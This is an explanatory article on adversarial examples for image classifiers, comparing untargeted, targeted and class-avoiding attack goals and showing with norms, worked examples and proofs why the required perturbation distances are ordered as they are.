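# Untargeted, targeted and class-avoiding adversarial examples, and how far each must move an input

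## Classifiers, decision regions and the smallest change that alters an answer

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Some attackers want any wrong answer, some want one particular wrong answer, and some want any answer that is not on a list of answers to avoid. The size of the alteration needed, measured as a distance in the space of possible inputs, depends on which of these the attacker wants.

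### From an input to a class

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one class from a fixed list. For a neural network, an image is a long row of numbers: one brightness value per pixel in a greyscale picture, three per pixel in a colour picture, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. From these numbers the network computes a raw score for every class, the logit of that class, and the class with the largest logit is the answer. In symbols, if $Z_1(x), \dots, Z_K(x)$ are the logits of $K$ classes at the input $x$, then the classifier returns

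$$C(x) = \arg\max_i Z_i(x).$$

Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph the logits 4.1 for cat, 3.2 for dog and −0.5 for fox. The network's answer is cat, and the margin of cat over dog (the difference between their logits) is 0.9. Most networks then apply the softmax function, which turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, here 70.6%, 28.7% and 0.7%. People read these as probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it never changes which class comes first.

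An image with $n$ values is also a point in a space with $n$ dimensions, so a 32 × 32 colour picture, which has 3,072 values, is a point in 3,072 dimensions. Most intuitions from two dimensions carry over to this space. Every point has a largest logit, so every point gets a class, including the vast majority of points that look like static. (In a Purdue University lecture, *Lecture 33 Adversarial Attack*, Chan (2020) contrasts this largest-score rule with voting between pairs of classes, which leaves some points undecided.) The rule therefore divides the whole space into decision regions, one for each class. A class's decision region is the set of all inputs that the classifier assigns to that class.

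Two neighbouring regions meet where their logits are equal and the margin between them is therefore zero. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) describes this boundary as a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space, and notes that the shortest straight path from an input to the boundary meets it at a right angle. An attacker must move the input across such a boundary to change the classifier's answer.

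*Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) notes that a small change may take an image out of its decision region even when the region is large and all in one piece. The boundary can also be close in many directions. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports large subspaces around natural images, across several architectures and datasets, in which the boundary is only marginally farther away than at its closest point.

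This closeness came as a surprise when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found it in image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that altered the answer. In one set of pictures, the network AlexNet labelled all the altered images as ostriches. Attacks on simpler classifiers were already known. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, traces them to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier, and credits Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering much the same method in 2013.

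### Measuring a change

Write the change as $\delta = x' - x$, the list of differences between the altered input and the original. A norm boils this list down to one number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three norms that most work on adversarial images uses:

- L0 is the number of pixels altered. In a colour image a pixel counts once if any of its three values differs.
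- L2 is the Euclidean length of the change: square every difference, add up the squares and take the square root.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

Suppose an attacker changes the brightnesses of a four-pixel greyscale image from (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9). The differences are (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0). Two pixels have changed, so L0 is 2. The L2 length is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = \sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$. The largest absolute difference is 0.4, so L∞ is 0.4.

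Now compare a second attacker who shifts all four pixels by 0.25 each, the first two up and the last two down.

| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25) | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The second change is larger under L0, the first is larger under L∞, and the two are equal under L2. A distance is therefore not much use unless its norm is stated. Carlini and Wagner do not name a best norm, arguing that none matches human judgements of similarity perfectly. The choice of norm also affects which networks look strong. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, attacked 20 networks whose makers had tried to harden them, all trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. The network that came first against L∞ changes was in the bottom half against the other norms they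 tested.

Many papers report a fourth number, the mean squared error (MSE). It is the squared L2 length divided by the number of input values:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{n}.$$

Both changes in the table have an MSE of 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625. If an attacker halves every difference, the L2 length falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but the MSE falls by a factor of four, to 0.015625. For images of the same size, the L2 ratio is the square root of the MSE ratio. Papers report different measures, so a fourfold gap in one may be the same as a twofold gap in another. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, use the MSE, as do Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, who call it a squared L2 distance. Szegedy and colleagues used the square root of the MSE.

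The division by $n$ also matters when comparing images of different sizes. Scionis and colleagues list the customary L2 limits for testing as 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and an ImageNet picture at the common size of 224 × 224 has 150,528, so the limits come to an MSE of about 0.00008 and 0.00006. The ImageNet limit is therefore tighter per value, even though it is six times as large in L2 distance.

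The same arithmetic helps explain a result from Szegedy and colleagues. On handwritten digits, crafted changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of simple networks to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. A digit image has 784 pixels, so the noise has an L2 length of about $\sqrt{784} = 28$, compared with roughly 1.7 for the crafted change. But the noise is spread over 784 dimensions, so its component along any one fixed direction is typically only about 1, while the crafted change lies entirely along a direction that leads to a boundary. A network's tolerance of random noise is therefore a poor guide to how near its boundaries are.

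### How small a change, and how often

There are two questions to ask about an attack, and papers answer sometimes one and sometimes the other.

One is how small a change suffices. The answer is the minimal distance of the input: the size of the smallest change that moves it into the decision region of a class the attacker accepts, under a stated norm. Formally,

$$d(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that } C(x+\delta) \text{ is acceptable and } x+\delta \text{ is a valid input},$$

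where "valid" means, for images, that all values stay between 0 and 1. Every input has its own minimal distance.

An attack can also be measured by how often it succeeds when the size of the change is limited. The tester fixes a budget $\varepsilon$, such as an L∞ change of 8/255 (eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale), and allows any change up to that size. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds within this budget.

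An attack on $x$ can succeed within the budget exactly when $d(x) \le \varepsilon$, so the best achievable success rate at $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs whose minimal distance is at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose five images have minimal distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6. The best achievable rate is 0% at a budget of 0.1, 60% at 0.5, 80% at 1.0, and 100% from 1.6 on. Plotting this rate against the budget gives a staircase from 0 to 100%, which looks like a smooth curve when there are thousands of images. The minimal distances determine the whole curve, whereas a success rate at one budget gives only a single point on it.

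Researchers often draw this curve upside down, as the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right at each budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed it as a way to see robustness as a whole instead of at a single perturbation size. Converting between the two versions requires care with inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave these out of the attack success rate, so accuracy under attack equals ordinary accuracy times one minus the success rate. If a network classifies 90% of clean images correctly and an attack succeeds on 60% of those, its accuracy under attack is 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%.

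The curve gives the success rate at a given budget, which is the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds at that size. It also gives a typical distance, which is the size needed to reach a chosen share. Brendel and colleagues report the median, the size at which the attack succeeds on half the inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report the MSE at which it succeeds on 90%, which they call MSE<sub>90</sub>. These two distances can differ a lot on the same network if a few inputs are much harder to move than the rest.

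Accuracy at a single budget can also mislead when the curves of two networks cross. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, the best of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks classified about 77% of inputs correctly at the customary L2 budget of 0.5. But when they varied the budget, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. Many papers have nonetheless reported results for only one budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) counted 22 papers on the subject at three leading conferences, and 12 of them did so.

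All of this describes the true minimal distance, which usually cannot be computed exactly for a neural network. An attack that finds a working change of size 0.7 proves that the minimal distance is at most 0.7. An attack that finds nothing proves very little, because a better search might have succeeded. Any error in a measured distance therefore makes it too large, and any error in a measured success rate makes it too low.

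### What the attacker can see

How well the search works depends partly on what the attacker knows. An attacker with full ("white-box") access has the network's architecture and all its parameters. The most valuable benefit is being able to compute the gradient, which is how fast each logit would rise or fall if each input value went up a little. For an input of 3,072 values, a single backward pass through the network gives all 3,072 slopes for a logit, and together they point in the direction that changes the answer fastest. Carlini and Wagner assume full access throughout. Few real attackers have it, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that the assumption is meant to test a system against the worst case.

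An attacker with limited ("black-box") access, such as a user of a commercial image-recognition service, can only submit inputs and see what comes back. *SoK* (2023), a review of such attacks, grades this feedback from scores for all classes, to scores for the top few, to the winning label alone. With scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging the input and watching how the scores change. A label alone is much less informative, because it stays the same until the input crosses a boundary. Brendel and colleagues showed that an attack can still succeed using only labels. Their Boundary Attack starts from a heavily altered input that already gets an answer acceptable to the attacker, then takes random steps along the boundary towards the original, keeping only those that leave the answer acceptable. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*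 (2026) reports that attacks relying on labels often need up to tens of thousands of queries.

The minimal distance depends only on the classifier, the input, the norm and the answers the attacker will accept. The attacker's access to the classifier affects how close they can get to that distance and how much effort that takes.

Attacks on a face recognition system can differ in which answers the attacker will accept. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that let the wearer either evade such a system or impersonate someone else. In an untargeted attack, the wearer wants to pass for anyone else. In a targeted attack, the wearer wants to pass for one chosen person, such as the manager whose face unlocks the safe. In an avoidance-based attack, the wearer belongs to a group on a watch list and wants to pass for anyone who is not on it.

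## The three goals defined by the answers the attacker accepts

The three spectacle wearers differ only in which names would count as success. If we write each goal as a list of the answers the attacker accepts, the same definition covers all three attacks.

### One definition for all three

Let $Y$ be the set of all classes and $s$ the source class, the class of the original input. The attacker picks a set $T$ of acceptable classes, and the attack succeeds when the classifier's answer to the altered input, $C(x')$, is in $T$.

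- Untargeted: $T = Y \setminus \{s\}$, every class but the source.
- Targeted: $T = \{t\}$, one chosen class $t \neq s$.
- Avoidance: $T = Y \setminus A$, every class outside an avoided set $A$, which contains $s$ and leaves out at least one class.

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) write the untargeted and targeted goals as a single problem of minimizing the distance subject to $C(x') \in T$. Avoidance fits the same problem with a different $T$.

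Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Selective Untargeted Evasion Attack*, motivate avoidance with a military example. An army alters the cover of a tank so that an enemy's classifier will misread it. If the classifier now answers "armoured vehicle", the answer is wrong but the army has gained little. It needs an answer other than tank, armoured vehicle or self-propelled gun. Suppose the classifier has those three classes plus lorry and bus:

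| Classifier's answer | Untargeted | Avoiding the three military classes | Targeted at bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | fails | fails | fails |
| Armoured vehicle | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Self-propelled gun | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Lorry | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Bus | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

The untargeted and targeted goals are the two extremes of avoidance. The goal is untargeted if the attacker avoids only the source class, and targeted at $t$ if the attacker avoids every class except $t$. With ten classes there are $2^9 - 1 = 511$ possible avoided sets, of which one gives the untargeted goal, nine give targeted goals and 501 fall in between. Avoidance is a separate goal only when there are at least four classes. With three, an attacker who avoids the source and one other class has only one answer left, so the goal is targeted.

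The same definition can be written in logits. The attack succeeds when the highest-scoring acceptable class beats the highest-scoring avoided class:

$$m_T(x') = \max_{j \in T} Z_j(x') - \max_{i \notin T} Z_i(x') > 0.$$

For the untargeted goal, this becomes the best rival's logit minus the source's. For the targeted goal, it is the target's logit minus its best rival's. In their review *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli have the attacker maximise each of these within a fixed budget. Suppose the altered tank gets the logits 2.0 for tank, 3.1 for armoured vehicle, 1.2 for self-propelled gun, 2.6 for lorry and 0.4 for bus. The untargeted margin is 3.1 − 2.0 = 1.1, so that attack has succeeded. The avoidance margin is 2.6 − 3.1 = −0.5 and the targeted margin for bus is 0.4 − 3.1 = −2.7, so those two attacks have failed.

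Some work on guarantees uses a slightly different condition for the targeted case. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) defines targeted robustness as a radius within which the originally predicted class's logit stays at least as high as the target's. In the tank example, lorry's logit is higher than tank's (2.6 against 2.0), so the condition fails for lorry even though the classifier's answer is armoured vehicle. A radius that meets the condition rules out the target, but it may be shorter than the true distance to the target's decision region. The untargeted version, which requires the condition for every other class at once, avoids this problem because the original class stops being the top class exactly when another class's logit exceeds its own.

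### Two classes, rejected inputs and existing mistakes

When a classifier has only two classes, there is only one wrong answer, so all three goals are the same. *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of attacks and defences by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), points this out for targeted and untargeted attacks. A spam filter that sorts mail into spam and legitimate messages has two classes, as does a malware detector that answers malicious or benign.

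If a classifier can decline to answer, the attacker has to decide whether rejection, which is effectively one more class, belongs in $T$. *Accessorize to a Crime*, the 2016 study by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues that the spectacle frames come from, describes systems that name a person only if that person's probability exceeds a threshold. Rejection by such a system is a failure for the person at the safe but probably the best possible outcome for the person on the watch list.

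The classifier gets some inputs wrong before any attack. Suppose it already labels a photograph of a cat as a dog. If the source class is the true class, cat, an untargeted attacker doesn't need to change the image, so the minimal distance is 0. The distance is also 0 for a targeted attacker who wants "dog", but one who wants "fox" still has to change the image. An attacker who wants to avoid a set of classes has already succeeded unless that set includes dog.

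These zeros can distort averages. Carlini and Wagner report results for three choices of target: the easiest wrong class (best case), one drawn at random (average case) and the hardest (worst case). They note that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the best-case change is 0 for 20% of inputs. Suppose eight images each need a change of 0.5 and two are already misclassified. The mean is 0.4, which understates the change that the correctly classified images need. Zeros are rarer with random targets. With ten classes, a misclassified image already has one of the nine possible wrong labels, so a random target requires no change only one time in nine. Leaving misclassified images in the test therefore tends to exaggerate the gap between untargeted and targeted attacks.

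Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that many papers require the original input to be classified correctly, while some accept any altered input that gets a different answer from the original. Sharif and colleagues needed correct classification first, because a network that has never seen the wearer will always misidentify them, which would make a test of evasion meaningless. They therefore trained two networks to recognise the people who would wear the frames.

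### Three meanings of "wrong"

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found that the literature uses three different comparisons to decide whether the answer to an altered input is wrong. Here $y(x)$ denotes the true class of $x$.

- Prediction change: $C(x') \neq C(x)$. The answer differs from the classifier's original answer.
- Corrupted instance: $C(x') \neq y(x)$. The answer differs from the true class of the original input.
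- Error region: $C(x') \neq y(x')$. The answer differs from the true class of the altered input.

The last two definitions differ because changing an image can alter what it really shows. For example, adding enough ink to a handwritten 3 can turn it into an 8. The table compares the three definitions for an original image that is truly a 3.

| Original answer | What the altered image truly shows | New answer | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
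|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | no | no | yes |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | yes | no | no |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | no | yes | yes |

In the second row, the altered image shows an 8 and the classifier labels it correctly, but two of the definitions still count it as an adversarial example. In the third row, the classifier has kept its old label even though the true class has changed, and only the error-region definition counts this as adversarial. In the fourth row, the alteration corrects a mistake the classifier made on the original image.

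The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions agree if the classifier was right about the original input. The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree if the change leaves the true class alone. When both conditions hold, all three definitions agree. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that this is nearly the case in practice, with accurate classifiers and small changes.

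A perfect classifier has no error region, so its minimal distance is infinite under the error-region definition. It still has decision boundaries, and an attacker who turns a 3 into an 8 crosses one, so the classifier could look fragile under the other two definitions.

Diochnos and colleagues also give a simple example where the definitions produce very different numbers for an imperfect classifier. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the distance is the number of bits flipped. The classifier answers yes only if every bit on a certain list is 1, and the correct answer follows the same kind of rule with its own list. Suppose the classifier checks 20 bits, but only two of them are on the correct rule's list.

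Under prediction change, the classifier nearly always answers no at first, so the attacker has to switch on every checked bit that is off, which takes 10 flips on average. Under the error-region definition, the attacker only has to switch on whichever of the two relevant bits are off, which takes one flip on average. The true answer is then yes, but the classifier still answers no because some of the other 18 bits it checks are almost certainly off. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the true answer is already yes for a quarter of inputs, and the classifier is almost always wrong on these without any flips. For the rest, the attacker must make the classifier answer yes, and the average over all inputs is 7.75 flips. The same classifier's average robustness therefore ranges from 1 to 10 flips depending on the definition. Such a classifier is plausible, since FIND-S, a textbook learning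 algorithm, often learns rules with many superfluous conditions.

Diochnos and colleagues conclude that the error-region definition should be the default. Their case seems strong, but the definition is hard to apply to images because someone has to know the true class of every altered picture. Most experimenters instead keep the change small and assume that the true class stays the same. That assumption is safer for some budgets and norms than for others. A change of 8/255 to each brightness value is unlikely to turn one animal into another, but an L0 budget of a few dozen pixels may be enough to redraw a digit.

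Targeted attacks complicate these definitions, a point Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues mention only briefly, because the condition $C(x') = t$ specifies the classifier's answer without reference to the true class. For that answer to count as wrong under prediction change, $t$ can't be the classifier's original answer. Under corrupted instance, $t$ can't be the original input's true class. The error-region definition instead restricts the altered input, whose true class must not be $t$. Suppose an attacker wants a 3 read as an 8 and redraws it as an actual 8. If the classifier reads it as an 8, the attack has met the targeted goal without causing an error.

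### Goals that are easy to confuse with these

An acceptable set specifies only which classes may come first. Some systems use more of the ranking, such as those that show the user five suggested labels. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) describes top-k robustness as keeping the correct class among the $k$ highest-scoring ones. To defeat it, the attacker must raise at least $k$ other classes above the source class. For $k = 1$ this is the untargeted goal. For larger $k$ no acceptable set can express the goal, because two outputs can have the same top class while one ranks the source class second and the other ranks it fiftieth.

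A successful targeted attack often leaves the true class near the top of the network's ranking. In *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation*, Zhang and Wu ran Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack on ResNet-50, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. With a long search, the attack reached its target on every image, but the true class stayed in the top five on 87% of them, and its average rank was 2.6. With a much shorter search, the true class was in the top five on about half of the images, probably because a longer search finds a smaller change that lifts the target just past the true class and does little else. An untargeted attack that pushed directly against the true class left it in the top five on only 6.7% of images, at an average rank of about 306. However, such attacks usually change the image much more because they aren't designed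 to minimize the change.

Zhang and Wu's goal is stricter than the ordinary targeted one. The attacker prescribes the $k$ highest classes in order, so $t_1$ must come first, $t_2$ second, and so on down to $t_k$. With $k = 1$ this is an ordinary targeted attack. They tested it with $k$ up to 10.

Other attackers are selective about the inputs they alter. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign, not the reverse. An attacker can also craft a single change that fools the network on many images from some source classes but mostly doesn't affect the rest, which makes the failure less conspicuous. In both cases, the choice of which source classes to attack is separate from the set of answers the attacker accepts for each altered input.

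The goal may also involve more than one classifier. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Targeted Adversarial Example in Evasion Attack on Deep Neural Network*, imagine a road sign that one model reads as "stop" and another as "left turn", while a person sees "right turn". Each model has its own set of acceptable answers, and the same altered input must satisfy both $C_1(x') \in T_1$ and $C_2(x') \in T_2$. Khan, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?*, ask more generally whether one change can steer several models in arbitrary, pre-set ways, which they call "selective fooling".

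### Where the names come from

In computer security, "targeted" originally described which inputs an attack concerned, not which wrong answer the attacker wanted. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls an attack targeted if it concerns one particular input and indiscriminate if it concerns a broad class of inputs. A spammer who has to get one specific message past the filter is making a targeted attack, while a spammer who has many variants and needs only one to get through is making an indiscriminate attack. The paper analyses only two-class problems, where each input has just one possible wrong answer, so "targeted" could refer to the input without ambiguity.

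Image classifiers with ten or a thousand classes made the choice of answer matter. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, list four goals:

- Confidence reduction makes the classifier less sure of its answer. The answer itself need not change, so this goal has no acceptable set.
- Misclassification is the untargeted goal.
- Targeted misclassification means producing any input at all that gets a chosen answer, such as a pattern of speckles that the network labels as a digit. There is no original image, and therefore no distance to measure.
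- Source/target misclassification starts from a given input and aims for a given class. This is what most later papers simply call a targeted attack.

In face recognition, Sharif and colleagues used the term "impersonation" for passing as a specific other person and "dodging" for passing as any other person. Two years later, *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) treated these as synonyms for targeted and untargeted attacks. Strictly, dodging requires the system to identify the attacker as someone else, so getting a face rejected doesn't count.

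| Work | Any wrong answer | One chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | misclassification | source/target misclassification |
| Sharif and colleagues | dodging | impersonation |
| Carlini and Wagner | untargeted | targeted |
| Yuan and colleagues | non-targeted | targeted |
| Biggio and Roli | error-generic | error-specific |

Biggio and Roli chose their terms to end the conflict with the older security usage. They separate attack specificity (which inputs the attacker cares about) from error specificity (which answers), and they decline to use "targeted" for the latter. However, a diagram they reprint from their earlier work uses the labels "targeted evasion" and "indiscriminate evasion" to distinguish attacks by error specificity. Yuan and colleagues instead use "specificity" as the category name for the choice of answer. That meaning is now the usual one. DIN SPEC 92001-2,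 a German specification from 2020, defines a targeted attack as an attempt to force a specific output class.

Avoidance has no settled name. Kwon, Kim and colleagues introduced the phrase "avoided classes" in 2019 and called the attack "selective untargeted". But "selective" has another meaning in Kwon's work on recognising people by their walk, where a "selective adversarial example" is an input that a friendly system classifies correctly and an enemy system misclassifies.

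## Why the goal fixes the order of the distances, with a worked example

Whatever the attack is called, its goal can be described by a set $T$ of classes the attacker will accept. For a given classifier, input and norm, $d_T(x)$ is the minimal distance when the attacker accepts any class in $T$, and $d_j(x)$ is the minimal distance to the decision region of a single class $j$. *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers*, by Xiao, Stibor and Eckert, defines such a distance for each class separately, because an advertiser of medicines would rather have a disguised message classified as lifestyle than as politics. These per-class distances determine the distance for every goal.

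### The nearest acceptable class decides

The minimal distance for a set is the smallest of the distances to its members:

$$d_T(x) = \min_{j \in T} d_j(x).$$

If an altered input meets the goal, the classifier gives it some class $j$ in $T$, so it lies at least $d_j(x)$ from the original. Hence $d_T$ can't be smaller than the minimum of $d_j(x)$ over the classes in $T$. It can't be larger either, because the nearest point in the region of the class in $T$ that attains this minimum also meets the goal.

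That nearest point usually lies on a boundary, where two classes tie. In the distances below, a tie counts as a success. A real attacker moves the input slightly further, as Chan (2020) advises in *Min-Distance Attacks*.

The proof holds for regions of any shape and for any norm, so it applies to a linear classifier, a deep network or a lookup table, and under L0 as well as L2 and L∞.

If the attacker drops some classes from $T$, the minimum runs over fewer numbers, so it either stays the same or rises. Shrinking $T$ can therefore never shorten the distance. For a source class $s$, an avoided set $A$ and a target $t$ outside $A$, the acceptable sets are nested, $\{t\} \subseteq Y \setminus A \subseteq Y \setminus \{s\}$, which gives

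$$d_{\text{untargeted}}(x) \;\le\; d_{\text{avoiding } A}(x) \;\le\; d_{\text{targeted at } t}(x).$$

The right-hand inequality is guaranteed only when the target is outside $A$. If $A$ contains the nearest wrong class, an attack that targets that class may move the input a shorter distance than one that avoids $A$.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write that targeted attacks typically need larger changes than untargeted ones. The inequality shows that a targeted attack never needs a smaller change than an untargeted one on the same input, but it doesn't determine the size of the gap. The gap is zero if the target is the nearest class, and it has no general upper limit.

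Measured distances can still be in the wrong order. Suppose a targeted attack on an image succeeds with a change of 0.6 and an untargeted attack on the same image succeeds with 0.7. The targeted result is also a successful untargeted attack, so the untargeted search missed a smaller change that works.

A gap between targeted and untargeted distances can also appear when all classes are equally hard to reach on average. Suppose one image is at distance 1 from class P and 3 from class R, and another is at distance 3 from P and 1 from R. An attacker who always targets P needs an average change of 2, and so does one who always targets R. An untargeted attacker picks the nearer class for each image and needs an average change of only 1.

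Guarantees follow the same order. A certified radius is a distance within which a proof rules out every successful attack. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, study such radii for cases where only some mistakes matter, such as a malignant tumour classified as benign. In randomized smoothing, the system classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most frequent answer. Let $p_A$ be the share of copies that get this answer, $p_B$ the largest share that any harmful class gets, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. The certified L2 radius is

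$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With fewer harmful classes, $p_B$ can only fall, so the radius can only grow. Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and four classes get 80%, 15%, 4% and 1% of the copies. The radius is 0.47 if all three wrong classes are harmful, 0.65 if only the last two are, and 0.79 if only the last one is.

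Xin and colleagues prove this ordering in general, with equality when the harmful set contains every wrong class or just the one target. The radius for a harmful set also equals the ordinary radius whenever the set includes the runner-up.

### Four classes on a plane

Take inputs with only two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a classifier with four classes whose scores are

$$S = 0, \qquad P = x_1 - 1, \qquad Q = 2x_1 - 4, \qquad R = x_2 - 2.5.$$

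At the origin the scores are 0, −1, −4 and −2.5, so the classifier predicts S, the source class. Distances are in L2, and for now the inputs can take any values.

P's score equals S's at $x_1 = 1$. At the point (1, 0), Q and R score −2 and −2.5, both lower than P and S, so the distance to P is 1. R's score equals S's at $x_2 = 2.5$. At (0, 2.5), P and Q both score below zero, so the distance to R is 2.5.

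At (2, 0), Q's score equals S's, but P's score is higher, at 1, so the classifier outputs P. Q's score rises twice as fast as P's as $x_1$ increases, and the two are equal at $x_1 = 3$, where both are 2. Changing $x_2$ doesn't help, because neither score depends on it, so the distance to Q is 3.

These three numbers settle every goal:

| Goal | Acceptable classes | Minimal distance |
|---|---|---|
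| Untargeted | P, Q, R | 1 |
| Avoiding Q | P, R | 1 |
| Avoiding R | P, Q | 1 |
| Avoiding P | Q, R | 2.5 |
| Targeted at P (avoiding Q and R) | P | 1 |
| Targeted at R (avoiding P and Q) | R | 2.5 |
| Targeted at Q (avoiding P and R) | Q | 3 |

The table also has an example of the exception to the ordering. Avoiding P costs 2.5, while targeting P costs 1.

In Carlini and Wagner's terms for targets, the best case here is 1, the worst case is 3 and the average case is (1 + 2.5 + 3) / 3 ≈ 2.17. The gap between best and worst has no upper limit. If Q's score were $2x_1 - 101$, Q would overtake P only at $x_1 = 100$, and the untargeted distance would still be 1.

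### What it costs to avoid a class

Let $d_{(1)} \le d_{(2)} \le \dots \le d_{(N)}$ be the distances to the $N$ wrong classes, sorted from nearest to farthest. An attacker who avoids some of these classes chooses the first one on the list that is still acceptable. Avoiding one more class therefore increases the distance only if that class was the nearest acceptable one and no other acceptable class is equally near. In the example, avoiding Q or R adds no distance, but avoiding P adds 1.5.

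If the attacker avoids exactly the $k$ nearest wrong classes, the distance becomes $d_{(k+1)}$. No other set of $k$ avoided wrong classes can require a larger distance, because at least one of the $k+1$ nearest must remain. Two avoided sets of the same size can therefore require very different distances, so we can't infer much about the distance from the number of avoided classes alone.

Suppose the attacker's avoided classes are a random selection of $m$ out of the $N$ wrong ones. The distance is $d_{(i+1)}$ if the selection includes the $i$ nearest classes but not the next, which happens with probability

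$$\binom{N-i-1}{m-i} \Big/ \binom{N}{m}.$$

In the four-class example, avoiding one wrong class at random leaves the distance at 1 two times out of three and raises it to 2.5 otherwise, so the average is 1.5. Avoiding two at random leaves one random class as the target, so the average is again 2.17.

With ten classes, nine are wrong. If the attacker avoids four of them at random, the nearest wrong class is still available 56% of the time, and at least one of the two nearest is available 83% of the time. With 1,000 classes, ten random exclusions include the nearest wrong class only about 1% of the time. But few attackers would choose at random. The army that wants its tank mistaken for something harmless excludes armoured vehicles and self-propelled guns, which are probably among the nearest classes.

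### The nearest boundary and the nearest region

The distances in the example came from comparing scores by hand. For a linear classifier a formula does part of the work. Let each class have the score $Z_i(x) = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $w_i$ is a list of weights and $b_i$ a constant. The source class and a rival $j$ tie on a flat surface, their pairwise boundary. The source's margin over $j$ falls fastest if the attacker moves in the direction $w_j - w_s$, and it then falls by $\|w_j - w_s\|_2$ per unit of distance. The L2 distance to the pairwise boundary is therefore the margin divided by the length of the weight difference:

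$$\rho_j(x) = \frac{Z_s(x) - Z_j(x)}{\|w_j - w_s\|_2}.$$

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, describe the numerator as a distance to cover and the denominator as the speed. (The lemma in which they state this leaves out the constants $b_i$, which make up the whole margin in our example, but their attack uses the full logits.) A rival with a low score can be close if its score rises quickly. Q has the lowest score of all at the origin, yet its pairwise boundary is closer than R's:

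| Class | Margin of S at the origin | Length of weight difference | Distance to pairwise boundary | Distance to region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| R | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The difference between score and distance also matters on real images. Melamed and colleagues show two ImageNet photographs on which AutoAttack fails. AutoAttack is a standard suite whose targeted attacks try the nine highest-scoring rival classes. Their attack ranks classes by margin divided by speed, and it succeeds on both photographs with classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

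The distance to a pairwise boundary is only a lower bound on the distance to class $j$'s region, because $j$ must have a higher score than all the other classes, not just the source. For Q, the bound is 2 and the true distance is 3.

For the untargeted goal the smallest of these bounds is exact, since only one rival has to draw level with the source:

$$d_{\text{untargeted}}(x) = \min_{j \neq s} \rho_j(x).$$

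The class with the nearest pairwise boundary also has the highest score at the point where the attacker reaches that boundary. If a third class scored higher there, the attacker would have crossed that class's boundary earlier, so that boundary would have been the nearer one. The bound is therefore also exact when the nearest class is the target. For any other target, the bound may be too low, and it can even put classes in the wrong order, as it does with Q and R.

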